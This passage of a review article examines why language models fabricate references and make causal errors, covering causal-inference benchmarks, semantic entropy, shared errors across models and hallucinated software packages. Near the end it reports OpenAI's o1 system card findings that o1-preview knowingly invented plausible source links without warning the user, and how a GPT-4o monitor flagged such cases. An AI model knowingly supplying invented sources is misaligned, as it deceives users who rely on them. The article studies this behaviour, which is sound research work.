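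When the researchers mixed the two orders, the models made a different error. They tended to conclude from "X happened before Y" that X causes Y, known as the post hoc fallacy. All three sizes of model did this more than 33% of the time, the rate expected from choosing among the three claims at random, and the larger models did it more often than the smaller ones.

That threshold is low, however, because a model that correctly ruled out the later event as the cause and then guessed between the other two claims would choose "X causes Y" half the time. A second test, with only the options "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", is more informative. The smallest model chose the causal claim 71.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Even this is not clearly a mistake, because the model could not answer that the evidence was insufficient. The researchers also tested pairs in which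 X did cause Y, and their method of writing passages made causally linked events likely to appear together, which may have given the model a valid clue.

In the experiment, the best evidence that X caused Y was a counterfactual statement, such as one indicating that Y would not have happened without X. After training on these statements, the smallest model chose the correct causal claim only 28.7% of the time, slightly less often than chance. It was better at ruling out causes. It rejected the idea that a later event caused an earlier one 76.9% of the time, and after training on statements about where events happened, it correctly found no link between unrelated events 84.5% of the time.

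The models therefore responded to order in time, which is weak evidence of a cause, but not to counterfactuals, which are strong evidence. One would expect this from a model that learns which events go together without working out what the statements imply. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the models had to judge each claim without step-by-step reasoning. The post hoc error also became less common when the researchers added explicit statements about which events did and did not cause others.

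### Inferring causes from correlations

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can follow the formal rules for inferring causes from correlations. In its test, Corr2Cause, a model reads a description of how a few variables are related and judges whether a causal claim follows. The variables are just letters, so knowing real facts doesn't help.

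In a simple item of this kind, there are three variables, A, B and C, and nothing else affects more than one of them. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. Does it follow that A directly causes C?

A and B are independent, so neither directly causes the other. A and C must be directly linked, and so must B and C. This leaves four possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Do A and B correlate? | Do they correlate among cases with the same value of C? |
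|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | Yes | No |
| A ← C ← B | Yes | No |
| A ← C → B | Yes | No |
| A → C ← B | No | Yes |

Only the last arrangement makes A and B independent, so A must cause C, and the claim is valid. For example, A could be the quality of a farmer's seed, B the rainfall and C the size of the harvest.

Now suppose instead that A and B correlate, but not among cases with the same value of C. Ice cream sales and attendance at swimming pools might be related in this way, with C as the temperature. The first three arrangements all fit, and A causes C in only one of them, so the claim does not follow. The two items differ by only a few words but have opposite answers. (Both also assume that no effects cancel each other out by coincidence.)

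The full test has 1,162 items with up to six variables. Only about 15% of the claims are valid, so a model could get 85% of the answers right by rejecting every claim. The researchers therefore use a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision, the share of the claims accepted by the model that are valid, with recall, the share of valid claims that it accepts. Scores range from 0 for rejecting every claim to a maximum of 100%, and accepting every claim scores 26.4%. GPT-4 scored 29.1%, and the best of the 17 models, a much smaller one called BART MNLI, scored 33.4%. Jin's team compare these scores with 20.4% for random guessing, but accepting every claim is a higher baseline, and GPT-4 beat it by less than three percentage points.

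The researchers then trained models on more than 200,000 similar items. Scores rose sharply, but fell again when the researchers reworded the claims or reversed the alphabet (A, B and C became Z, Y and X), although neither change affects the logic.

| Model after training | Original items | Reworded claims | Reversed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7% | 55.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.3% | 56.0% | 32.0% |
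| LLaMA 2 7B | 92.9% | 52.2% | 49.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5% | 65.0% | 47.0% |

The trained models had evidently learned patterns in the wording instead of a general method. The design of the test may have created one such pattern. To avoid causal loops, the researchers ordered the variables and allowed only earlier ones to cause later ones. If the variables' letters followed the same order, a model could have learned that causes come earlier in the alphabet than effects, and reversing the letters would have made this shortcut give wrong answers. After the reversal, RoBERTa-Large MNLI recognized 30.3% of valid indirect causes, down from 93.9%, and 70.8% of direct causes, down from 96.9%. This shortcut cannot explain everything, because the drop for direct causes was much smaller.

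### How reasoning models changed the scores

Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave the same test to models that reason before they answer. They used either one prompt or a sequence of four. In the sequence, the model had to remove links between independent variables, find the patterns that fix the direction of some arrows, work out the remaining arrows where possible, and judge the claim. None of the models received special training for the test.

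| Model | F1 with one prompt | F1 with four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 48.6% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, full version | 64.6% | 79.8% |
| o3-mini | 66.3% | 83.8% |

These scores are far above GPT-4's 29.1%, although part of the difference comes from the instructions. Even the single prompt named a standard method for solving such problems and listed its steps. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) guided five earlier models through the same method one question at a time. All five improved, but Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar note that most still scored below 50%. Much of the later gain therefore probably comes from the reasoning models themselves.

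Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not test whether their results hold up under rewording. Sgouritsa's team did, and their prompts still helped when the variables were renamed or the claims paraphrased. This suggests that rewording harms a model less if it follows explicit steps than if it learned the answers from examples. The models in the table date from early 2025, so current models may score higher.

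The two researchers also examined the errors that an ordinary model, Llama 3.3 70B, made in the first step. A single statement that two variables are independent is enough to remove the link between them. But Llama was more likely to handle a pair correctly if the prompt contained more such statements about it. The average was 4.1 statements for pairs it got right and 2.9 for pairs it got wrong. The model seems to have responded to repetition instead of following the logic, as the explanation from imitation would predict.

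The smaller DeepSeek-R1 model is the same Llama model with further training in reasoning. It made no mistakes in this step on about 100 problems where Llama had made at least one, and it repeatedly went back to check each pair. Choosing problems that Llama had failed exaggerates the difference, but later training can evidently overcome some of the habits that a model acquires from text.

### Why false references name prominent authors

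Imitation might also explain why false references tend to name prominent researchers, since their names appear most often in papers on the subject. A model can also imitate titles by combining common phrases. The false titles that chatbots gave for Kalai's dissertation contained the phrases "Efficient Algorithms for" and "Algebraic Methods in", which could begin many real titles in computer science.

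Simple imitation, however, would not produce the skew that Zhao's team measured. Genuine references name prominent researchers more often than obscure ones, and the team found that false references do so even more often. If one person's name appears in 10% of genuine references on a subject, a model that imitates those references should use it in about 10% of its false ones. Something must therefore amplify the difference between prominent and obscure researchers.

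Temperature could do this. If p_i is the model's original probability for option i, a temperature of T changes it to

p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each author's name is a single token, and that a model assigns a probability of 10% to one prominent author and 1% to each of 90 others.

| Temperature | Chance of naming the prominent author |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
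| 0.25 | 99% |

At low temperatures, an answer that is modestly more likely than others in the training text becomes much more likely in the output. Post-training could have a similar effect if it concentrates probability on the most likely answers. This would also help explain why chatbots seem to favor well-known researchers when they recommend real papers.

The audits that found the skew did not test this explanation directly, because they examined published papers and chatbot answers without controlling the models' training data. A direct test would be to train several models on the same invented literature, varying only how often each author's name appears, and then count the names in the models' false references. Repeating the test at different sampling temperatures would show whether temperature amplifies the effect.

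Another experiment by Joshi and colleagues provides indirect evidence. They trained a model on a smaller set of statements about invented events and divided the pairs of events into ten groups by how often each pair appeared. The model relied more on the order of mention for pairs that appeared more often, so repetition strengthened a tendency copied from the text. But the effect was clear only when the training text mentioned the later event first, and the experiment involved numbered events, not authors.

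Imitation explains some features of false references less well. They tend to list fewer authors than genuine references and are less likely to put the most senior author last, whereas faithful imitation would reproduce the usual number and order of authors. Perhaps models stop a list of authors early, or start with the best-known name because it is the most probable, but both ideas need testing.

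### Causal questions that no text has answered

In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues reported more favorable results for models' causal abilities. According to Joshi's team, they found that GPT-4 outperformed all existing methods on a range of tasks, including working out which variables cause which and answering questions about what would have happened if circumstances had been different.

Zečević and colleagues argue that some of these results show only that the model has memorized causal facts. In one of the tests, the model has to identify which variable causes the other in 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature. The test comes with real measurements and official answers, though its creators do not guarantee that all the answers are correct. The language model is given only the names of the variables, so it can answer from the text it was trained on. A good score is therefore compatible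 with the parrot account. A model that scores well is still useful to someone who wants to know an established cause, regardless of how the model produces the answer.

Success on new problems is harder to explain as recitation. The Corr2Cause problems use abstract letters as variables, and most of their answers are unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The test has been public since 2023, so later models may have trained on some of it. But if o3-mini had memorized the answers, splitting the problem into four steps should not have raised its score by 17.5 percentage points.

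The study by Dettki and colleagues also counts against pure recitation. Some of its prompts gave the causes names such as "u8jzPde0Ig", which a model could not have read about. When the names were ordinary, the models' answers did not differ significantly between stories about the economy, the weather and society. The researchers also fitted their formula for combining two causes to ten of the eleven kinds of question and used it to predict a model's answers to the eleventh. For several models, these predictions were about as accurate as they were for the students, or more accurate. A collection of separately memorized facts would be unlikely to produce such consistent answers. However, the prompts stated the causal links, and many models still reasoned less well when a prompt contained irrelevant text.

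One way to reconcile these findings is to distinguish imitating facts from imitating methods. The training text contains worked arguments as well as conclusions, and a model that has learned a method from those arguments can apply it to variables nobody has written about. This is still imitation in a broad sense, but it allows for real inference. The parrot account is more convincing for models that answer immediately, as in the contingency task of Carro and colleagues, than for models that reason in steps.

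The models' internal signals are evidence against the claim that they are completely indifferent to truth. When asked about a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, the models often gave the familiar answer, but probes could recover the answer that the evidence supported. A model that merely reproduced familiar statements would probably not represent that answer internally. But this does not refute Hicks and his coauthors, because a bullshitter in Frankfurt's sense may know the truth and speak without regard to it.

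## Whether the same errors recur

Two simple ways to check whether an error is systematic are to ask the same model the question again and to ask a different model. The four explanations imply different results.

| Explanation | Same model, asked again | A different model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Errors about the same obscure subjects, but with different details | Errors about those subjects too, with other details |
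| Rewards for guessing | The same best guess, if the model maximizes its score | A guess instead of "I don't know", but not necessarily the same one |
| Failed recognition | An answer whenever the name is familiar, often one strongly associated with it | The same answer only if both models learned the same association |
| Imitation of text | The same common mistake | The same mistake, if it was common in both models' training text |

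For a single model, repetition is good evidence of a systematic error only at higher temperatures, because near zero almost any answer comes back.

### Measuring how much answers vary

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines a program's random draws. For example, when asked what the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. The researchers treat consistent errors as a different problem, with causes such as mistakes in the training text or faulty reasoning.

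To detect confabulations, they measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning. They first sample several answers to the same question, usually ten, at a temperature of 1. Another language model then sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The last step is to calculate the semantic entropy:

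SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

Here p_c is the probability of meaning c. In the simplest version, it is the share of the sampled answers in that group.

Suppose someone asks a model ten times which journal published the invented article by Orlov and Reyes on night shifts. Five answers name *Sleep and Labour*, three name the correct *Journal of Occupational Memory*, and two name *Annals of Shift Work*. The semantic entropy is

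−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

The table compares this with other possible results.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Three journals, named five, three and two times | 1.03 |
| Ten different journals | 2.30 |
| The correct journal every time | 0 |
| The same wrong journal every time | 0 |

The method cannot distinguish the last two cases, because it measures disagreement between answers and a repeated error produces none. Farquhar's team state this limit. The method can also group answers wrongly. In one of their examples, a model always gave the right year for the launch of a television service but only sometimes added the day. The method treated the answers with and without the day as different, and flagged a correct answer.

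Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance. A version that ignored meaning scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.687. The classifier could in principle also detect consistent errors. Because it still did worse, Farquhar and colleagues conclude that arbitrary errors are a major part of the total. But the experiment's design made that result more likely, since the researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of the questions in order to induce confabulations. They also used models from 2023, such as LLaMA 2.

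Kalai and colleagues compared two answers from each model to every SimpleQA question, which gives a rough estimate of how often newer models repeat their errors. About a third of the errors passed this consistency check for three of the models and two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5, and most of those that passed were repeated errors. Claude had abstained on about a third of the questions before the check, which may have removed many of its less stable guesses. Even on short factual questions, a substantial minority of errors are stable, and they may be the majority for a model that often abstains.

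### References that come back

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), the audit of ten commercial models, ran each request for references three times. Titles that appeared in only one of a model's three answers matched a real work 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles that appeared in two or three. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a work was real. The share of titles that were real was 16.5% for those cited by one model, 87.4% for those cited by two, and 95.6% for those cited by three or more.

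Naser describes the last figure, 95.6%, as a 5.8-fold improvement, but that ratio compares the best group of titles with the worst. Of all the references in the audit, 58.3% were real, as were 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's. These two percentages are not exactly comparable with the 95.6%, because they count every reference and it counts each title once. Still, keeping only the titles that three models agreed on would raise the share of real references by much less than a factor of 5.8, and would discard genuine works that only one model had cited.

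These percentages give the chance that a shared title is real. Judging whether the same errors recur requires the chance that a false title is shared, which also depends on how many titles fall into each group. The next table combines the published percentages with invented numbers of titles.

| Models citing the title | Share real | Titles (invented) | False titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16.5% | 600 | 501 |
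| Two | 87.4% | 200 | 25 |
| Three or more | 95.6% | 200 | 9 |

Here 34 of the 535 false titles, or 6%, come from more than one model. If half of all titles were shared, and only 87.4% of those were real, the figure would rise only to 13%. Likewise, if a model repeated half of its titles, about 13% of its false ones would be among them. Most false titles therefore do not recur, for any plausible group sizes.

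This is to be expected if the explanation from rare facts is right. It counts against a literal reading of the explanation from rewards, under which a model should give the same best guess every time.

The audit could miss recurring errors because a model might cite the same paper in all three runs but garble its title differently each time, which would count as three unrelated errors. Many of the references that the audit classed as false are probably corrupted citations of real works. Only 6% of them resembled nothing in the databases, and a model with web search classified 71 of 75 references that narrowly missed the strict threshold as real works.

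### Wrong answers that models share

Multiple-choice tests give a very different picture. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. If a question has k options and the models choose among the wrong ones at random, they will agree with a probability of

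1/(k − 1)

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, by 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on HuggingFace after adjusting for other factors. Most of the agreement therefore has a cause common to models from different companies. Agreement was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had different developers and designs.

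Models could share errors because they share training text, as the explanation from imitation suggests. They may also do so because test writers choose tempting wrong options. A third possibility is that some of the official answers are wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, a 2024 analysis of 37 models, found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the official answer was mistaken or more than one option was correct. Such questions are rare, but they might help explain why better models share more errors, since a very accurate model makes few other errors.

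*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports still higher agreement. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If this average includes questions that only one model got wrong, it is too high, because a lone wrong answer counts as full agreement. Voting can correct errors that differ from model to model, but not errors that most of the models share. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

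These results are consistent with the audit of references, because a multiple-choice question gives the model a few wrong answers to pick from, while an invented title could be any of an enormous number of word combinations. A task in which models freely invent short names would be a better comparison.

### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers share code in packages, which others download by name from a public registry. Models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Security researchers study which of these names recur, because an attacker could publish malware under one and infect the computers of people who follow the advice.

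Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and found 205,474 different invented package names. They then reran 500 of the prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%.

Some invented names are evidently stable answers to a particular prompt, while others are chance results. If every invented name had a 50% chance of returning, only about one in a thousand would return all ten times, so errors of a single kind would not produce this pattern. The test favors the stable names, because a prompt that nearly always produces an invented name is more likely to have done so in the original run. The 43% therefore describes the errors users encounter better than it describes the full range of names a model could invent.

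Different models seldom invented the same name. In the same study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the experiment with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models invented 2,282 names, and all five invented 104 of them (4.6%).

That percentage understates how often shared errors occur, because it counts each name once however often it appears. The 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 times (42%) that the models mentioned an invented package, even though most of the distinct invented names came from only one or a few models. Naser's figures also count each title once, so they might hide a similar pattern among references.

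Churilov measured the overlap between two models' invented package names by dividing the number that both produced by the number that at least one produced. The average across pairs was 0.219. In Naser's audit, the same measure was between 0.15 and 0.25 for most pairs, but it covered all cited titles, including real ones. Models thus overlap about as much in their invented package names as in their entire reference lists.

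Churilov suggests two reasons why models invent the same names. Tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by an informal name, and models from several companies could learn that name from the same pages. Models may also extend a naming convention too far, as when they try to install part of a larger package as a separate package. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character. All this fits the imitation explanation, although Churilov cannot tell whether the models learned the names from shared text or learned the same conventions independently.

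A faulty check can make models look more alike than they are, just as a wrong official answer can. Churilov first reported 127 shared package names, but the revised analysis removed 26 of them because they came from correct code. In those cases, the package's name differs from the name that programmers use to load it.

Recurrence also depends on people asking similar questions. According to *WildCode Revisited* (2025), 210 of the 285 invented Python module names in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations appeared only once. But common questions can produce the same false name for many users. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado noticed models repeatedly recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli". Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and people or automated systems downloaded it 30,000 times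 in three months. The count does not separate out downloads that began with a chatbot's advice.

Package names probably recur more than titles partly because they are shorter. Suppose a model's most likely token has a probability of 80% at every step. The model will produce the most likely three-token name 51% of the time (0.8³), but the most likely twelve-token title only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). The name therefore looks like a more systematic error than the title, even though the probability at each step is the same.

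### Fabricated references in many papers

A fabricated reference could appear in many published papers because models invent it repeatedly or because authors copy it from each other. Audits of published papers are poorly suited to finding either kind of repetition. For example, the method of Zhao and colleagues can treat a title as real if several papers cite it, so it tends to miss fabrications that recur.

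In Naser's results, about 4.4% of the titles that three or more models cited had no match in the databases. These may be invented titles that recur across models, but some may be real works that the databases lack, or real titles that several models garble in the same way. To identify invented titles that recur, researchers could collect fabricated titles from published papers and then ask models many times, without search, for references on the same topics. If a title came back in the models' answers, copying between authors could not fully explain why it recurs.

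### What is predictable about a false reference

False references often have a recognizable form, even when their exact wording is unpredictable. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of the text, such as title length and number of authors, without access to any database. He trained it on references from nine models and tested it on those from the tenth. Across the held-out models, the average AUROC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini. "Et al." appeared in 5% of the false references and 22% of the real ones, and the false references also gave slightly more recent years.

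Part of this success may come from how the audit defined a false reference. Its matching score included points for correct authors and years, so an incomplete list of authors made a reference more likely to count as false. Models also cite many of the same real papers, so the classifier's training data probably included some of the tenth model's genuine references.

Errors in corrupted citations also follow patterns. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of bibliographic records, the venue was wrong in 87% of the records with a wrong year, and the DOI was wrong in 98% of the records with a wrong venue. The models seem to have rarely retrieved a different paper, since only 14 of the 1,372 faulty records had three or more details from another work. About 62% of the errors were omissions, so incomplete records may explain many of the errors that occurred together. Nearly two thirds of the faulty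 records had only one or two errors.

The rate of false citations is systematic, since it rises for obscure and recent work. Their form is partly systematic, and similar across models from different companies. The exact title is mostly random, although the field is easier to predict, as is the tendency to name prominent authors. Asking the model again is a useful check for a fabricated title but a weaker one for a wrong year or venue, because the model has fewer plausible years and venues to choose from and so is more likely to repeat the error.

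### What is predictable about a false cause

The same tests are harder to apply to causal claims. Many causal questions have only two possible answers, so any two models that get one wrong will give the same wrong answer. The more useful measure is how often models fail on the same questions. If two models each get 30% of the questions wrong independently, both will be wrong on about 9% of them. A much higher figure would indicate shared errors, although it could also mean that some questions are harder for every model.

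The figures for repeated runs in the contingency experiment by Carro and colleagues appear to contain a copying error, so the experiment cannot show how stable a model's ratings are. The correct answer was also the lowest rating on the scale, so any wrong rating had to be too high.

A better test would use a scale from −100 (very harmful) to 100 (very effective) and give a model the same patients many times, in a different order each time. Random errors would fall on both sides of zero. An average well above zero would show a systematic tendency to see benefits, and the spread would show how much the model's judgment depends on chance.

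Other experiments provide better evidence that the content of causal errors can be systematic. In Yu and colleagues' study of prediction markets, a model often blamed the same irrelevant article for different price changes. The Llama 2 models that Joshi and colleagues trained favored claims that mentioned events in the same order as the training text. When the evidence in the prompt contradicted common knowledge about smoking, models often gave the familiar answer. In each case, someone who knew the topic, the order of mention or the common belief could have predicted the false claim. Such errors fit the explanation from imitation better than the one from rare facts.

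The rate of causal errors depends heavily on the model and the prompt. In the market study, one Qwen model attributed four times as many price changes to news as another did. In the study by Dettki and colleagues, irrelevant text made many models reason less well. Rewording the Corr2Cause test lowered the scores of models trained on it. The closest evidence that the errors take a consistent form is that models' summaries tend to state findings more broadly than their sources do.

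Causal errors thus seem more predictable in content than fabricated titles, though the comparison is indirect because the experiments used different models and tasks. If the difference is real, asking a model the same question again will catch fewer false causal claims than fabricated titles. For example, a model that always claims that coffee lengthens life has a semantic entropy of zero on that question, however weak the evidence.

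## Whether models know that a citation is false

A model can make an error, once or repeatedly, whether or not it has the information to avoid it. Researchers who study this usually say a model knows a fact if it states the fact reliably under some conditions. This means the model can use the information, not that it is conscious or intends to mislead anyone.

A model might write a false citation in three situations. The examples in the table use the invented article "Orlov and Reyes (2014)".

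| Situation | Invented example | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | It gives a different wrong year in each conversation | Rare facts |
| The model has the fact but states something else | It gives 2014 when someone asks only for the year, but 2011 in a reading list | Imitation of text, if the wording of the prompt makes the wrong year more likely |
| The model's reasoning shows that it is inventing | It reasons that it cannot look up articles, then supplies one anyway | Rewards for guessing |

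Failed recognition mainly explains why a model answers when it lacks the fact. It fits badly when the model states in its reasoning that information is missing, because the model has then recognized the gap.

### Asking who wrote the paper

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tested whether models can detect their own fabricated references without looking anything up. They asked six models, including GPT-4 and three versions of Llama 2, for five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as fabricated if there were no results. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with this method on at least 99.

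Next, the researchers asked the same model in three separate conversations who wrote each paper. The idea comes from police work, where detectives interview witnesses separately and compare their accounts. The model then estimated what percentage of the names each pair of answers had in common. A low average suggests that the title is fabricated.

| Title suggested by a model | Authors it named | Average overlap |
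|---|---|---|
| "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" | Braverman and three others; Gelles and two others; Rao and Yehudayoff | 0% |
| "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization" | Tukey in two of three answers | 33% |
| "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" | Hillier and Lieberman in all three answers | 100% |

(The averages are calculated from the names, assuming that the answer without Tukey shared no names with the other two.)

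GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, and the other models fabricated between 59.6% and 76.7%. For GPT-4, the author check had an AUROC of 0.878, where 0.5 is chance.

The researchers also asked the models directly whether each paper existed, ten times per title, and counted the yes answers. For GPT-4, the best version of this question scored 0.887, about the same as the author check. The author check worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Neither method was effective for the smallest Llama 2 model.

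Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" that it is fabricating a reference, and that the problem may lie in how models generate text instead of in their training. The author check alone does not show this, because inconsistent answers only indicate that the model has no settled information about the authors, as the rare-facts explanation would predict. GPT-4's answers to the direct question are stronger evidence, since it confirmed real titles more often than ones it had made up.

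Even so, GPT-4 may not have had this information when it began to write the title. Recognizing a finished title as unfamiliar may be easier than predicting that the next few words will form an unfamiliar one. The prompt also required five titles, so a model that could recall only three would have had to invent two or list fewer than five.

The last title in the table shows a weakness of the author check. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, and GPT-4 consistently gave their names for the false title. This could be considered a corrupted citation of the real book, in which case the model recalled the right authors. The check is therefore better at finding wholly invented works than garbled versions of real ones. It also cannot detect unsupported citations, because the works they cite are real.

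The check could also make the opposite error and reject a genuine paper, because a model may recall the title but not the authors and give inconsistent names. This might happen often with the open models tested by Chen and colleagues, which were worst at author names.

Agrawal's team tested models from 2023 or earlier, and current models may score differently. Kalai's team found that related checks still help with newer models for short factual answers, and Naser found the same for repeated titles, but neither test asked models who wrote the works they had just cited.

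### Wrong answers despite knowledge

A model can answer the same question wrongly in one prompt and correctly in another. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens in three small open models, using two sets of general-knowledge questions. They counted an answer as known if the model gave it in all six attempts, and as unknown if the model never gave it. They then repeated the questions with known answers, putting other text before each one.

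| Text before the question | Known answers that became wrong, first question set | Known answers that became wrong, second question set |
|---|---|---|
| A request to be factual and precise | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| A request for help in the voice of an invented person | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| A story about a weak student taking a hard test | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Three other questions with false answers | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

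For example, Llama 3.1 8B first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal. After a request to be factual, it answered "Arctic fox".

Some of these errors may reflect shaky knowledge. If a model's most likely answer is right but each random sample is right only 90% of the time, all five samples in the test would still be right 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so the researchers would often count the answer as known. The error rates may also include correct answers that were worded differently, because the researchers looked for an exact match. In a later study, they added stricter filters that removed between 10% and 45% of the apparent errors, although these filters were deliberately harsh and probably removed some real errors too.

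The differences between the prompts are harder to dismiss. False answers earlier in the prompt caused the most errors, as the imitation explanation predicts, because a text with several mistakes is likely to contain another. The rarity of the facts cannot explain this result, since the models could answer the same questions correctly.

Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to be factual regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that the models made despite knowing the answer, but at most 3.2% of those they made without knowing it. The contrast is partly due to how the researchers selected the questions, since the models could answer the first group correctly under a different prompt and had never answered the second group correctly. Still, it suggests that rewording a request might recover a paper's details only if the model has learned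 them.

### Errors with high certainty

Consistency checks work only if false answers vary more than true ones. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do when a model knows the right answer but gives a wrong one. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

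Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. Certainty in wrong answers was often higher in the chat versions of the models. In the original Mistral model, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while in its chat version about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9. Certainty in wrong answers was no lower in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 9-billion-parameter one.

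The researchers also compared errors under two prompts, one in a childlike voice and one with the story about the weak student. For each model, they divided the number of questions that produced a high-certainty error under both prompts by the number that did so under at least one. When they measured certainty by probability, this overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. Some questions therefore tend to produce confident errors, although the measure does not show whether the model gave the same wrong answer both times.

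Simhi and colleagues tested several existing methods that withhold uncertain answers, and all of them let a substantial share of the errors through. The method that samples repeated answers did worst. An author check would presumably have the same weakness if a model repeatedly named the same wrong author.

Neither study by Simhi's teams involved references, and the largest model they tested is small by current standards. But models may make the same kind of error with references, and GPT-4.1 plausibly did so when it misdated a much-cited paper in Niimi's test. Asking it for the paper's year in several differently worded prompts would show whether it had the right year and failed to use it.

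### References a model could not check

The reasoning that some models write before they answer sometimes refers to inventing a source. OpenAI (2024) reported such cases in the September version of its *o1 System Card*, which describes the safety tests of its first reasoning models. The company ran o1-preview on about 100,000 artificial prompts and used GPT-4o to check the reasoning and final answers for cases in which the model knowingly gave false information or left out something important.

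In one example, a user who had received a brownie recipe asked for more references. The model wrote in its reasoning that it could not retrieve actual web addresses and "should format plausible ones". It then listed 12 references that do not exist and did not warn the user.

OpenAI (2024) published new figures in December, when it released the full version of o1.

| | September 2024 | December 2024 |
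|---|---|---|
| Responses checked | 102,443 | 102,443 |
| Flagged as deceptive | 811 (0.79%) | 180 (0.17%) |
| Classed as "intentional hallucinations" | 389 (0.38%) | 43 (0.04%) |

Both versions report that intentional hallucinations occurred mainly when a user asked for sources that the model could not easily verify without internet access. The number of intentional hallucinations fell by about 90%, but it is unclear how much of the drop reflects a better model, because the December version uses different categories for the other flagged responses and its description of the method still refers to answers from o1-preview.

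The accuracy of the monitoring is also uncertain. GPT-4o correctly classified 92% of the examples in a small test set. If it had wrongly flagged 8% of all honest responses, it would have flagged about 8,000 of the 102,443, far more than it did, so it must have wrongly flagged less than 8% of honest responses to ordinary prompts. But the published figures do not show how many of the 389 cases were genuine, or how many GPT-4o missed.

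The percentages also understate the risk for someone who asks for references, because they cover every kind of prompt. If 1% of the prompts, or 1,024, asked for sources, and these accounted for 300 of the 389 cases, the model would have knowingly invented sources in 29% of its responses to those prompts.

### Knowing that a link is false, or only that it is unchecked

People can disagree about what the model knew in the brownie example. In *Why is o1 so deceptive*, an online discussion of the system card, one participant reported that GPT-4o treated one of the links as real. The link pointed to a real baking website with many brownie recipes, so a model could easily mistake a plausible address for a real one. If o1-preview made this mistake, it did not know that the link was false.

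In its reasoning, the model contrasted "actual" links with "plausible" ones and noted that it could not retrieve the actual ones. It therefore had enough information to warn the user that the links were unchecked. Another question in the discussion is whether the model knew that the user wanted real references, "in the sense that if you asked it, it would tell you". It very probably did, since any current chatbot can explain what a reference is for.

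The evidence in the December example is weaker. When a user asked for papers on a problem involving X-ray detectors, o1 listed four. OpenAI searched for the first and could not find it. The company writes that the reasoning suggests the model knew it could not find references, but the published excerpt only briefly summarizes that part of the reasoning, so readers cannot check this interpretation.

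A model can give a false citation without intending to deceive. OpenAI found no case in which o1-preview misled a user except to satisfy the request, and suggests that training a model to please users could produce this behavior. This fits both Kalai and colleagues' argument that models are rewarded for guessing and Hicks and his coauthors' account of models as indifferent to truth.

### Newer measurements

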